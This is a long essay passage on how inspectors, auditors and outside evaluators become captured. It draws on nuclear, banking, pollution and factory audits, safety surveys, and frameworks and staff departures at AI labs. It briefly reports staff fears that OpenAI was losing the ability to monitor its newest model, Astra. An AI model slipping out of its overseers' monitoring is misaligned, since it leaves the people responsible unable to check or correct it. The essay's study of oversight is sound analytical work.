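The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted resident inspectors in 1978, after a pilot that began in 1974. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

Each nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, and NRC policy is to assign three to sites with three reactors. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. They also ask employees about safety concerns and receive their allegations. Apollo's assessors at OpenAI are less free to hear from staff.

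The NRC tries to prevent capture in several ways. It discourages inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees, makes them disclose existing relationships, and moves them to another site after at most seven years, up from five. In a staff paper, the NRC (1997) judged that the five-year limit seemed to have helped inspectors stay objective, but it wanted to balance objectivity against experience and planned to try seven years. An inspection manual that the NRC (2026) issued in June also requires some resident inspectors to spend at least a week each year at another site. Inspectors who have just seen how another site works may notice what is odd about their own.

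The inspectors' agency, the NRC, can change, suspend or revoke a plant's licence. In 2004 it could also fine an operator up to $120,000 per violation per day, and the law required operators to give it complete and accurate information. It seldom used its strongest power, ordering an operating plant to shut down. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review for Congress by the General Accounting Office, counted one such order in the agency's 28-year history, issued in 1987 after the NRC found control-room staff asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

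The nuclear industry largely pays for its own inspection. In 2004, fees from regulated companies covered about $546 million of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's $626 million budget. But unlike a lab that hires its own evaluator, a plant operator cannot withhold the fee after a bad report or spend it on a more lenient inspector.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002 the energy company FirstEnergy found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of its reactor at Davis-Besse, in Ohio. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining, which had bulged and started to crack. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

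The NRC's investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. The agency had inspectors at the plant, and GAO found that they knew of many of the signs:

- Unexplained leakage of cooling water rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve the next year, but the leakage stayed at two to four times its old level. The NRC's limit was 1 gallon a minute.
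- Boric acid kept clogging the air coolers in the reactor building. They had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
- Filters on the radiation monitors usually lasted a month. From 1998 they clogged hundreds of times, and they collected rust particles as well. NRC inspection reports called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel".
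- In 2000 a FirstEnergy official, by his own account, showed one of the two resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor lid.

The inspector did not remember the photographs but had no reason to doubt the official. He told GAO that they would not have worried him at the time, because he did not know what rust and boric acid together might mean. His colleague thought he had probably read the report containing them and assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy recorded that it had cleaned the lid, but it had not finished the job.

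The inspectors therefore told their superiors little, and their superiors did not ask for more. The NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a "good performer", and plants with that label got fewer inspections and less discussion at regional meetings. The regional office was also short-staffed and concentrated on plants with worse reputations. In 2000 the agency began to restrict its inspection reports to matters of more than minor significance. The leakage was below the limit, so it no longer appeared in them.

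FirstEnergy had made cleaning the coolers part of routine maintenance, much as NASA had come to accept eroded O-rings. Inspectors who visited every day also got used to the cleaning.

The NRC then nearly found the problem another way. After another plant found dangerous cracks in similar tubes, the agency asked operators in August 2001 to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, but accepted a shutdown in mid-February instead. GAO found that the agency had no guidance for such a decision and had barely documented its reasons. The agency's risk estimate was too low, yet still exceeded the level it generally accepted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

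Only part of this looks like capture. GAO did not report that the inspectors had grown fond of the plant's staff, and a new inspector with the same training would probably have missed the same signs. The compromise over the shutdown looks more like deference, but that decision belonged to the agency's managers, not the two inspectors on site. An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable and blamed the agency, the plant's owner and the industry, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Department of Energy summary. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that a panel of senior managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations.

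In its reply to GAO, the NRC reasonably objected that it has to rely heavily on operators for accurate information. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant's safety. Prosecutors had the legal power to punish the deception, even though inspectors on site had not prevented it.

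The NRC also rejected a recommendation to look for early signs that an operator's approach to safety was getting worse, because it thought this came too close to managing the plant. GAO answered that it wanted the NRC to analyse such changes, not tell operators how to run their plants. A lab could raise the same objection to an embedded evaluator who asks how its managers treat bad news, and the evaluator could not rely on Congress to overrule the lab.

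### Deference at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York

The New York Fed supervises some of the largest American banks and has placed examiners in their offices. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its president William Dudley hired Columbia finance professor David Beim to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision.

Beim's confidential report, which later became public, described a culture too risk-averse to respond quickly to new problems. Some staff he spoke to believed that supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and so looked for problems less aggressively and did not follow them up forcefully. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to take that remark out, but he refused. He told PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) that they gave no argument and were simply embarrassed.

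The report also attributes the deference to examiners needing good relationships with bankers to do their work. Many thought a "non-confrontational style" would help, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. Examiners had legal authority to demand information, but getting it from people who liked them was quicker and more pleasant. Embedded reporters depended on soldiers in a similar way, but they also relied on them for protection from gunfire.

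Beim recorded opinions and did not count the problems examiners had missed. But the New York Fed commissioned the report, and the criticism came from its own employees, who had little to gain by making their workplace look weak.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 as one of a new group of examiners and was assigned to Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations before the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014.

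In one recording, her supervisor pressed her to soften her conclusion that Goldman lacked a company-wide conflict-of-interest policy that met the Fed's guidance. Other recordings concerned a deal to help the Spanish bank Santander look better capitalised. The supervisor privately called the deal "legal but shady", yet the examiners questioned Goldman about it only mildly. Afterwards one examiner suggested assuring the bank that their curiosity was not criticism, so that it would keep telling them about such deals.

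That suggestion is very useful evidence because it shows deference in an ordinary working conversation. The examiner reasonably feared losing information. An evaluator inside an AI lab has more reason to worry, since the lab can also end the visit.

The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for poor performance. Dudley and Beim both testified before the U.S. Senate in November 2014 (*Senate Hearing 113-570*). Dudley defended his staff and compared a bank supervisor to a fire warden rather than a police officer. Beim continued to criticise the institution, saying in Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's 'intensely deferential' regulatory culture* that employees who speak out are "frequently hammered down".

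Segarra had sued in October 2013, arguing that her dismissal broke a whistleblower protection law. A federal judge threw the case out in April 2014, and an appeals court upheld the decision the following year. The law covered reports of possible violations of a law or regulation, and the judge ruled that the Fed guidance Segarra had relied on was only advisory. The courts therefore never decided whether the New York Fed had treated Goldman leniently. Her defeat suggests that an examiner who thinks a bank is following the rules badly, without breaking any, may have little protection.

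Segarra chose what to record, journalists chose what to broadcast, and everything broadcast was about one bank. She was also in a dispute with her supervisor. But Beim had described the same habits two years before she arrived, based on what other employees told him, so the recordings are hard to dismiss as one unhappy examiner's view.

If Anthropic's evaluators became like bank supervisors, they would gain the authority to demand documents, but they might also become reluctant to ask awkward questions.

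### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Nobody knows how Segarra's colleagues would have behaved under different rules, because there was no comparison group. Four economists ran an experiment that included one in the Indian state of Gujarat, with the help of its pollution regulator. Their experiment is the best evidence available on what causes capture and what reduces it.

Since 1996 the state's more polluting factories had needed a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. The average factory paid about 24,000 rupees, less than the cost of properly taking and testing the samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings. The scheme had safeguards on paper. For example, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

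Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot, so it could not shop around for a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the work and a small profit.
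3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-test a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these back-checks, but not which readings the engineers would choose.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks closely earned more than those whose readings did not.

The researchers also ordered back-checks at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

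The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%, but suspiciously many readings still fell just under the limit.

Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The same firms reported much more truthfully when the factory no longer chose and paid them and someone checked their work. Readers should weigh complaints about evaluators' friendships and career histories with this result in mind, though such ties may also matter.

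Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed, but they have some evidence about two of them. Reported pollution had been falling until the accuracy bonus began, then jumped. At plants under the old rules, auditors were more accurate if one of their readings had recently been back-checked elsewhere, perhaps because they realised it could happen there too.

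Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of this gap, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11.

Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what factories did when they had reason to fear the consequences. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

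The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. But it persuaded the regulator. The revised scheme, dated January 2015, requires random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to.

The biggest obstacle to copying this at an AI lab is that safety culture can't be physically sampled and tested. A second team could still back-check part of an evaluator's work by reading the same internal documents or interviewing a random fifth of the same employees, then publishing where its conclusions differed. This would be particularly valuable for the redacted evidence behind METR's November assessment.

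### Factory auditors who come back

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay staff. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory over time, and adjusted for the usual fall in violations from one audit to the next.

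The average audit found 6.5 violations. The number varied with the audit's circumstances:

| Circumstances of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| An auditor had inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more training courses | About one more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
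| The visit was unannounced | Slightly more, but possibly by chance |

A postgraduate degree made no clear difference, but training in auditing did. Courses taught auditors, for example, how to spot a falsified payroll. Similarly, the Davis-Besse inspectors had plenty of general expertise but lacked one specific piece of knowledge.

This was not an experiment, so something else could explain part of these differences. The audit company said it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, and needed one qualified lead auditor on each team. This makes it less likely that the company sent returning auditors to factories it already knew were improving. The study also counts only the violations that auditors reported, so a returning auditor might be missing problems, or might have learned which ones were trivial.

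The 8% difference is much smaller than the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat. The two numbers measure different things, but the gap may also reflect who controlled the audits. Gujarat's factories chose their own auditors and could drop them, whereas the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. If that explains part of the gap, a lab's power to choose and dismiss its evaluator may matter more than the money. Anthropic could then have influence over METR because it chose METR, even though METR takes no cash from it.

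Cooperation sometimes makes a workplace safer than toughness does. In a separate study of what happened after such audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more when the monitoring signalled a cooperative approach and the auditors were highly trained. It was therefore reasonable for the New York Fed's examiners to value good relations with banks, but they were wrong to protect those relations by leaving questions unasked.

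### Features that reduce capture

The evidence is strongest for the Gujarat combination of assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and checking their work, and much weaker for any one of these measures alone. Central payment without random assignment would still let a company look for a friendly auditor, and higher pay without back-checks might not make a lenient auditor any stricter.

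| Feature | What the evidence suggests | A voluntary arrangement that the host can end |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Central payment was part of the Gujarat package; factory auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid | The lab or donors pay |
| Assignment | Random assignment was part of the Gujarat package and stopped plants from shopping for an auditor | The lab chooses the evaluator |
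| Rotation | Returning factory auditors reported 4% fewer violations, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports | Nobody has to rotate, and the lab can replace a critic early |
| Back-checks | They were part of the Gujarat package, and a recent check seemed to improve accuracy elsewhere | A second team can repeat the work only if the lab lets it in |
| Legal power | Gujarat's worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up most; Davis-Besse and the New York Fed show that power is not enough | The evaluator can complain in public or leave |

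Rotation is probably the most overrated of these. It is easy to write into a contract, and it breaks up friendships, but a new evaluator has the same reasons to be lenient if the same host chooses and can dismiss them. Rotation is also more disruptive at an AI lab than at a factory, because a newcomer needs months to understand the internal systems. Sending evaluators to a second lab for a week, as the NRC does with some of its inspectors, would keep more of their experience than replacing them.

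AI labs could adopt most of what the table lists without waiting for a law. For instance, several labs could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign evaluators and choose which findings a second team should check. But only legislators can give an evaluator the power to demand a document that a lab has changed its mind about sharing. Ough points out that Amodei's voluntary offer might make legislators less likely to intervene.

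## Surveys, departures and leaked documents as a check on access

Inspectors, evaluators and invited reporters learn about an organisation by going inside it. The public can also learn how it handles danger from staff surveys, published policies, resignations, leaks and lawsuits, and can use these to check what visitors have written. Companies influence these sources too. They commission many of the surveys and write the policies, and many people who leave an AI lab have signed contracts that limit what they can say.

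### The survey before the Snorre A blowout

A staff survey seems like a good way to counter selective exposure, because a company cannot steer an observer towards its most impressive employees if everyone answers the same questions. A 2003 staff survey of safety culture on Snorre A, a Norwegian platform run by the oil company Statoil, produced favourable results.

In November 2004 the crew was pulling old pipe out of a well so that Statoil could reuse the slot for a new well. They lost control of the well, and gas rose through the sea around the platform. Helicopters took most people off. Thirty-five stayed and restarted the main generators, at the risk of igniting the gas, so that they could pump fluid into the well and stop the flow.

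Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares the survey with two investigations of the blowout. The investigators described a much less careful organisation than anyone could have guessed from the survey. They found that Statoil had assessed the operation's risks poorly, broken requirements for the barriers that keep a well under control, and involved its managers too little.

The survey may still have measured the crew's attitudes accurately. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame a culture of "business performance optimization" that had absorbed safety-critical work, and credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform. Staff could have answered honestly about their own attitudes while the danger came from how the company planned its wells.

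Antonsen's comparison also covers only one platform and, like some other studies, starts from an accident, so it cannot show how often surveys mislead.

After the Snorre A accident, Statoil had another serious well incident in May 2010, on its Gullfaks C platform, and the regulator ordered follow-up studies. Part of the research institute IRIS's task was to explain why the measures Statoil took after Snorre A had not had the desired effect on Gullfaks C. When an AI lab announces that it has learned from an incident, an observer should ask a team that was not involved whether the lab's measures have had the desired effect there.

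### What surveys can predict

Other evidence gives surveys more support. *Workplace Safety*, a 2009 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Michael Christian and three colleagues, found fewer accidents and injuries where surveys showed a better safety climate. The correlation was roughly −0.4 when researchers averaged the answers of a whole work group, and about −0.14 when they used individuals' answers. By these figures, climate accounts for about 15% of the variation in injuries between groups, and about 2% between individuals.

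Some of this link probably arises because injuries lower climate scores. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted a workplace's climate score better than the score predicted injuries. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt may well rate safety lower.

The results are also hard to apply to AI labs because the accidents that labs most fear are more like oil-well blowouts than like most workplace injuries. Those injuries come from fairly ordinary accidents, which happen often enough for researchers to count. Blowouts are rare and have different causes, so a survey that helps to predict falls on an oil platform may be useless for predicting a blowout.

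Surveys have found signs of safety problems before a disaster. In March 2010 consultants from Lloyd's Register surveyed staff on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, for its owner, Transocean. Nearly half of those surveyed thought that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The rig exploded the next month, killing eleven people. But the consultants had also judged the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management, so a manager could have taken the results as good news.

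Norway's offshore regulator got awkward answers from senior people as well. NewsinEnglish.no's *Survey reveals offshore risk* reports that the regulator questioned 231 platform chiefs, operations leaders, technical staff and workers' representatives, and some admitted that operations had begun without measures to reduce the risk. The question came from the regulator rather than the employer. It was also about what people had done, which is harder to answer with a company slogan than a question about whether safety comes first.

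Interviews help too. When Norway's rail administration had its safety culture assessed, the questionnaires and interviews produced different results, and Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, concluded that questionnaires alone were not enough. Rolfsen worked for a consultancy that carried out such assessments, so he had a commercial reason to recommend the more expensive method. But Cram (2015), in *A Paradigm Shift In Organisational Safety Culture Evaluation And Training*, found that academics and people in industry had similar worries about questionnaires.

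No frontier lab appears to have published a survey of its safety climate. If one did, readers should first check what it asked. Staff at almost any company would answer favorably if asked whether it takes safety seriously. A better question would be whether their team had shortened a safety test in the past six months to meet a deadline, because an evaluator could compare the answers with the test records.

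### Grading companies on what they have written

Outsiders can read a lab's published policies without permission. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the non-profit SaferAI scored frameworks on 65 criteria and gave the chipmaker NVIDIA the highest score for risk culture. NVIDIA's framework describes building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs, and running regular safety drills. That description earned NVIDIA 75% for risk culture, but its overall score was 16%.

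SaferAI's score for NVIDIA reflects published commitments, so it would be the same if the company had never held a drill. SaferAI acknowledges this, and suggests that companies outside the frontier may publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out. xAI got 50% for risk culture, partly because it said it might survey employees about how AI is likely to develop, though their forecasts would show little about how they handle danger.

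The scores for letting staff speak up are more useful, because the commitments behind them are specific. Anthropic scored 90%. It promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if a complaint concerned the executive in charge of its safety policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not rule out retaliation. G42, an Emirati company, also scored 90%, though SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework.

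A specific commitment is valuable mainly because people can hold the company to it. A former Anthropic employee who received a threatening letter, for example, could cite the company's promise, and a journalist could publish both the letter and the promise. But a policy cannot show whether anyone has used the anonymous channel, or what happened to anyone who did.

Readers can sometimes learn more from a company's edits to a policy than from the policy itself. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on what its models could do, and Grok 4 exceeded the hacking limits when it came out in July 2025. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained those limits. xAI may have had a good technical reason, but it gave no clear justification. NASA and Thiokol likewise kept revising how much O-ring damage they would accept. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal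 councils that would review safety decisions, and its third replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

California can now fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) uses a wider range of evidence. The institute's staff gathered public documents, test results and incident reports on nine companies and sent each a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, choosing their own weights for the 37 indicators.

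| Company | SaferAI: risk governance | Index: governance and accountability | Index: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− | C |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | F | F |

Both assessments put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. They differ most on xAI. SaferAI scored xAI slightly above Google DeepMind based on the documents, and gave xAI 75% for its whistleblower protections. The Index's reviewers failed xAI, partly because they saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Whistleblower protections do little for employees if nobody is responsible for investigating the problems they report.

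Meta is a smaller example of the same gap. The reviewers thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for suppressing dissent in other ways. They also found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how the companies did business or which laws they supported. The reviewers compared espoused and practised values entirely from outside the companies.

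The Index has its own slant. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and the Index's indicators include whether a company endorsed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the institute organised in October 2025, and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. A company that disagreed with the institute could lose marks on both without being any less careful. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or gave a mix of As and Fs.

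The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. This finding depends less on anyone's judgement, because readers can check it by comparing the old and new texts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the changes as a sign that voluntary safeguards were eroding before governments had replaced them.

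### Jan Leike and the OpenAI exit agreements

Former employees know things that published policies don't contain. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led the team working on how to control AI more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that he accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Altman had dissolved the team, and a few weeks later he announced a new safety committee that he would help lead.

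Leike was about as well placed as anyone to judge. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of what it had secured by mid-2023, so a reporter could ask how much the team had received. But Leike had also lost an argument with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and people who win such arguments seldom resign and explain why. Within two weeks of resigning, he had joined Anthropic, a competitor.

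The same month, Kelsey Piper, then at Vox, revealed why so few former employees had said anything similar. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, and said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

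Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. His signature does not prove that he read every clause, and OpenAI said it had never done so. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Still, the documents showed that other senior people had used the threat in letters to departing staff, which no official visit would have revealed.

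The scarcity of complaints from former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is not evidence that the company treated safety well, because complaining could have cost them a great deal of money. Someone could reasonably have drawn that conclusion before the financial risk became known.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking labs to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who disclosed risks after other routes had failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) summarised their demands. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details of what had gone wrong and cited confidentiality agreements as the reason. The letter is therefore good evidence that staff felt unable to speak freely, but weak evidence about any particular danger.

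US senators took up the point in a letter that Senator Schatz's office put online. They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself.

### What lawsuits bring out

Lawyers can force a company to hand over documents and make its former leaders answer questions under oath. During Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, they questioned Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who had helped to briefly remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever confirmed writing a 52-page memo for the board's independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He also said that most of its screenshots had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked everything with the people concerned.

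Sutskever's admission weakens the memo as evidence, and he probably wouldn't have volunteered it in an interview. But lawyers ask about what helps their client, and Musk owned a competing AI company. The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its original mission, so it produced far more evidence about whether the company's leaders could be trusted than about how engineers treated a failed test. Companies also settle many disputes before the public sees any documents.

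Leaks have a similar bias. People tend to leak short, surprising and damaging documents, and would rarely leak the minutes of a meeting at which a team postponed a launch for good reasons. Full sets of documents are less biased. When METR compared Anthropic's private and public reports, it could see passages that made the company look careful as well as passages that didn't.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

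Jacob Coxon, whose resignation drew wide attention in September 2026, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In a post that got 159 million views, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that can improve itself. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face contributed to his decision to resign, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

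Coxon had worked at both companies, so he could compare them, which few critics can. He left about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He may have kept any shares he had already earned, but he probably gave up future ones by leaving, and he had no obvious commercial reason to criticise both firms.

But the post gives a judgement about where the industry is heading, and describes no test that Anthropic skipped or warning that it ignored. Hubinger, who stayed, agreed with him that AI could kill everyone but still thought Anthropic was "trying its best", so the two men apparently disagreed about whether the company's response was good enough. Readers who know neither man cannot tell from the posts who is right. The former Theranos employees who spoke to John Carreyrou were more useful because they described what the machines did, which he could check by having his own blood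 tested.

A company of Anthropic's size will lose a few people over safety however careful it is. Newton mentions another safety researcher who, distressed about the pace of progress, left in February to study poetry. The number of such departures might be informative if readers could compare it across labs and with the number of people who left for higher pay or because they were tired, but no lab publishes these figures.

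If a lab's most worried employees resign, those who remain will be more comfortable with its choices, and an evaluator who interviews only current staff will get too favourable an impression. METR or Apollo could correct for this by interviewing people who had left in the past year, if the lab released them from their confidentiality agreements for that purpose.

### Ivan Vendrov's version of early Anthropic

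Vendrov's memoir contradicts a visitor's account of the same company. Kevin Roose, who spent several weeks at Anthropic in 2023, remembered a place where business was an afterthought. Vendrov had joined in October 2022, hoping to help decide how Anthropic would use its models for good. He writes that by November he had found that others had already made most of those decisions, and that the company was pursuing dull commercial uses, such as automating customer support, to bring in revenue, raise more money and train bigger models.

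Both accounts could be right. Anthropic's staff talked about catastrophe when Roose visited, but its leaders could have settled on a commercial strategy months earlier. A visitor to the cafeteria would have heard the talk without necessarily learning of the strategy, which a junior employee would have noticed when their preferred projects kept losing out. It therefore helps to know a witness's position in an organisation.

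One lunch Vendrov describes comes close to exposing an underlying assumption in Schein's sense. Someone said they were all there because they were worried about human extinction, and a colleague answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on. The pause suggests that people did not often question the belief that they all shared this motive, though the colleague's reply shows that it could be questioned.

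Vendrov also includes details that favour Anthropic. He found its leaders very responsive to criticism, and when the company brought in a sushi chef, a co-founder objected on Slack that he would prefer rice and beans. These details are more believable because Vendrov was unhappy there. He slept badly and doubted that the company's research would work on much more powerful models. When he asked for time to pursue his own ideas, his manager told him to work longer hours.

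He relies mostly on memory, gives only the gist of conversations, and changed some personal details. He published in October 2026, more than three years after the events, when public opinion had turned against AI companies and Anthropic was about to go public. The few lines he quotes from his journal are probably the most reliable, since he wrote them before he knew how things would turn out. He does not describe anyone deciding whether a model was safe to release, perhaps because his confidentiality agreements covered such decisions or because staff as junior as he was took no part in them.

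### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. According to the three, she had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up. More than a thousand lab employees supported that idea in an open letter in July.

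A week later they published a four-page letter and their own accounts of why OpenAI had dismissed them. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and NPR reported the following:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked company secrets. He denied sharing any.
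- Wang said that the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she said, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked them to.

The letter also denied that the three had told The Information about fears that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor Astra, its newest model. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

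OpenAI denied this. It said an investigation had found that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep outside evaluators and preserve the ability to monitor models. OpenAI gave no specifics, and METR declined to comment.

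Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal in detail, so OpenAI's vagueness is only weak evidence against it. The researchers had their reputations to defend and chose what to disclose. Wang's explanation, for example, covers why she could still open the inbox, but the reports do not make clear whether she read anything in it after she no longer needed access. All three accounts could also be partly true, since a company already suspicious of the researchers' outside contacts might have looked harder for violations.

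OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it had dismissed two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that his discussions with outsiders had been normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this. Safety researchers belong to a community that extends across labs, charities and evaluators, so sharing drafts with friends elsewhere may seem ordinary to them but look like leaking to their employer. The two episodes could reflect that difference, although a critic might take them as proof that OpenAI uses its confidentiality rules against troublesome safety researchers.

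Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, other employees could easily have concluded that speaking up was dangerous. Korbak said that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. His colleagues learned that the man who dealt with METR had gone, and they heard conflicting explanations. The crew of the USS Carl Vinson, by contrast, saw a shipmate commended for admitting a mistake.

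The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to limit outside evaluators much more tightly. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than six weeks later. But it restricts how Apollo's assessors can talk to staff, so the second fear is harder to rule out.

OpenAI could find out whether its staff are now afraid to speak by letting an outside body survey them anonymously and publish the results. The survey on the Deepwater Horizon suggests asking staff whether their colleagues are afraid, because frightened people may be willing to report fear in others even if they may not admit their own.

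## Which observations carry weight, and the terms of access that produce them

Almost everything outsiders have learned about AI labs has more than one explanation. OpenAI may have dismissed three safety researchers because they broke its rules or because they were troublesome. Anthropic's employees may talk about extinction because the company is careful or because it hired people who already talked that way. Readers can estimate how often an observation would turn up at a lab with a sound safety culture and how often at one without, instead of choosing the explanation they find more convincing, which can't settle the question.

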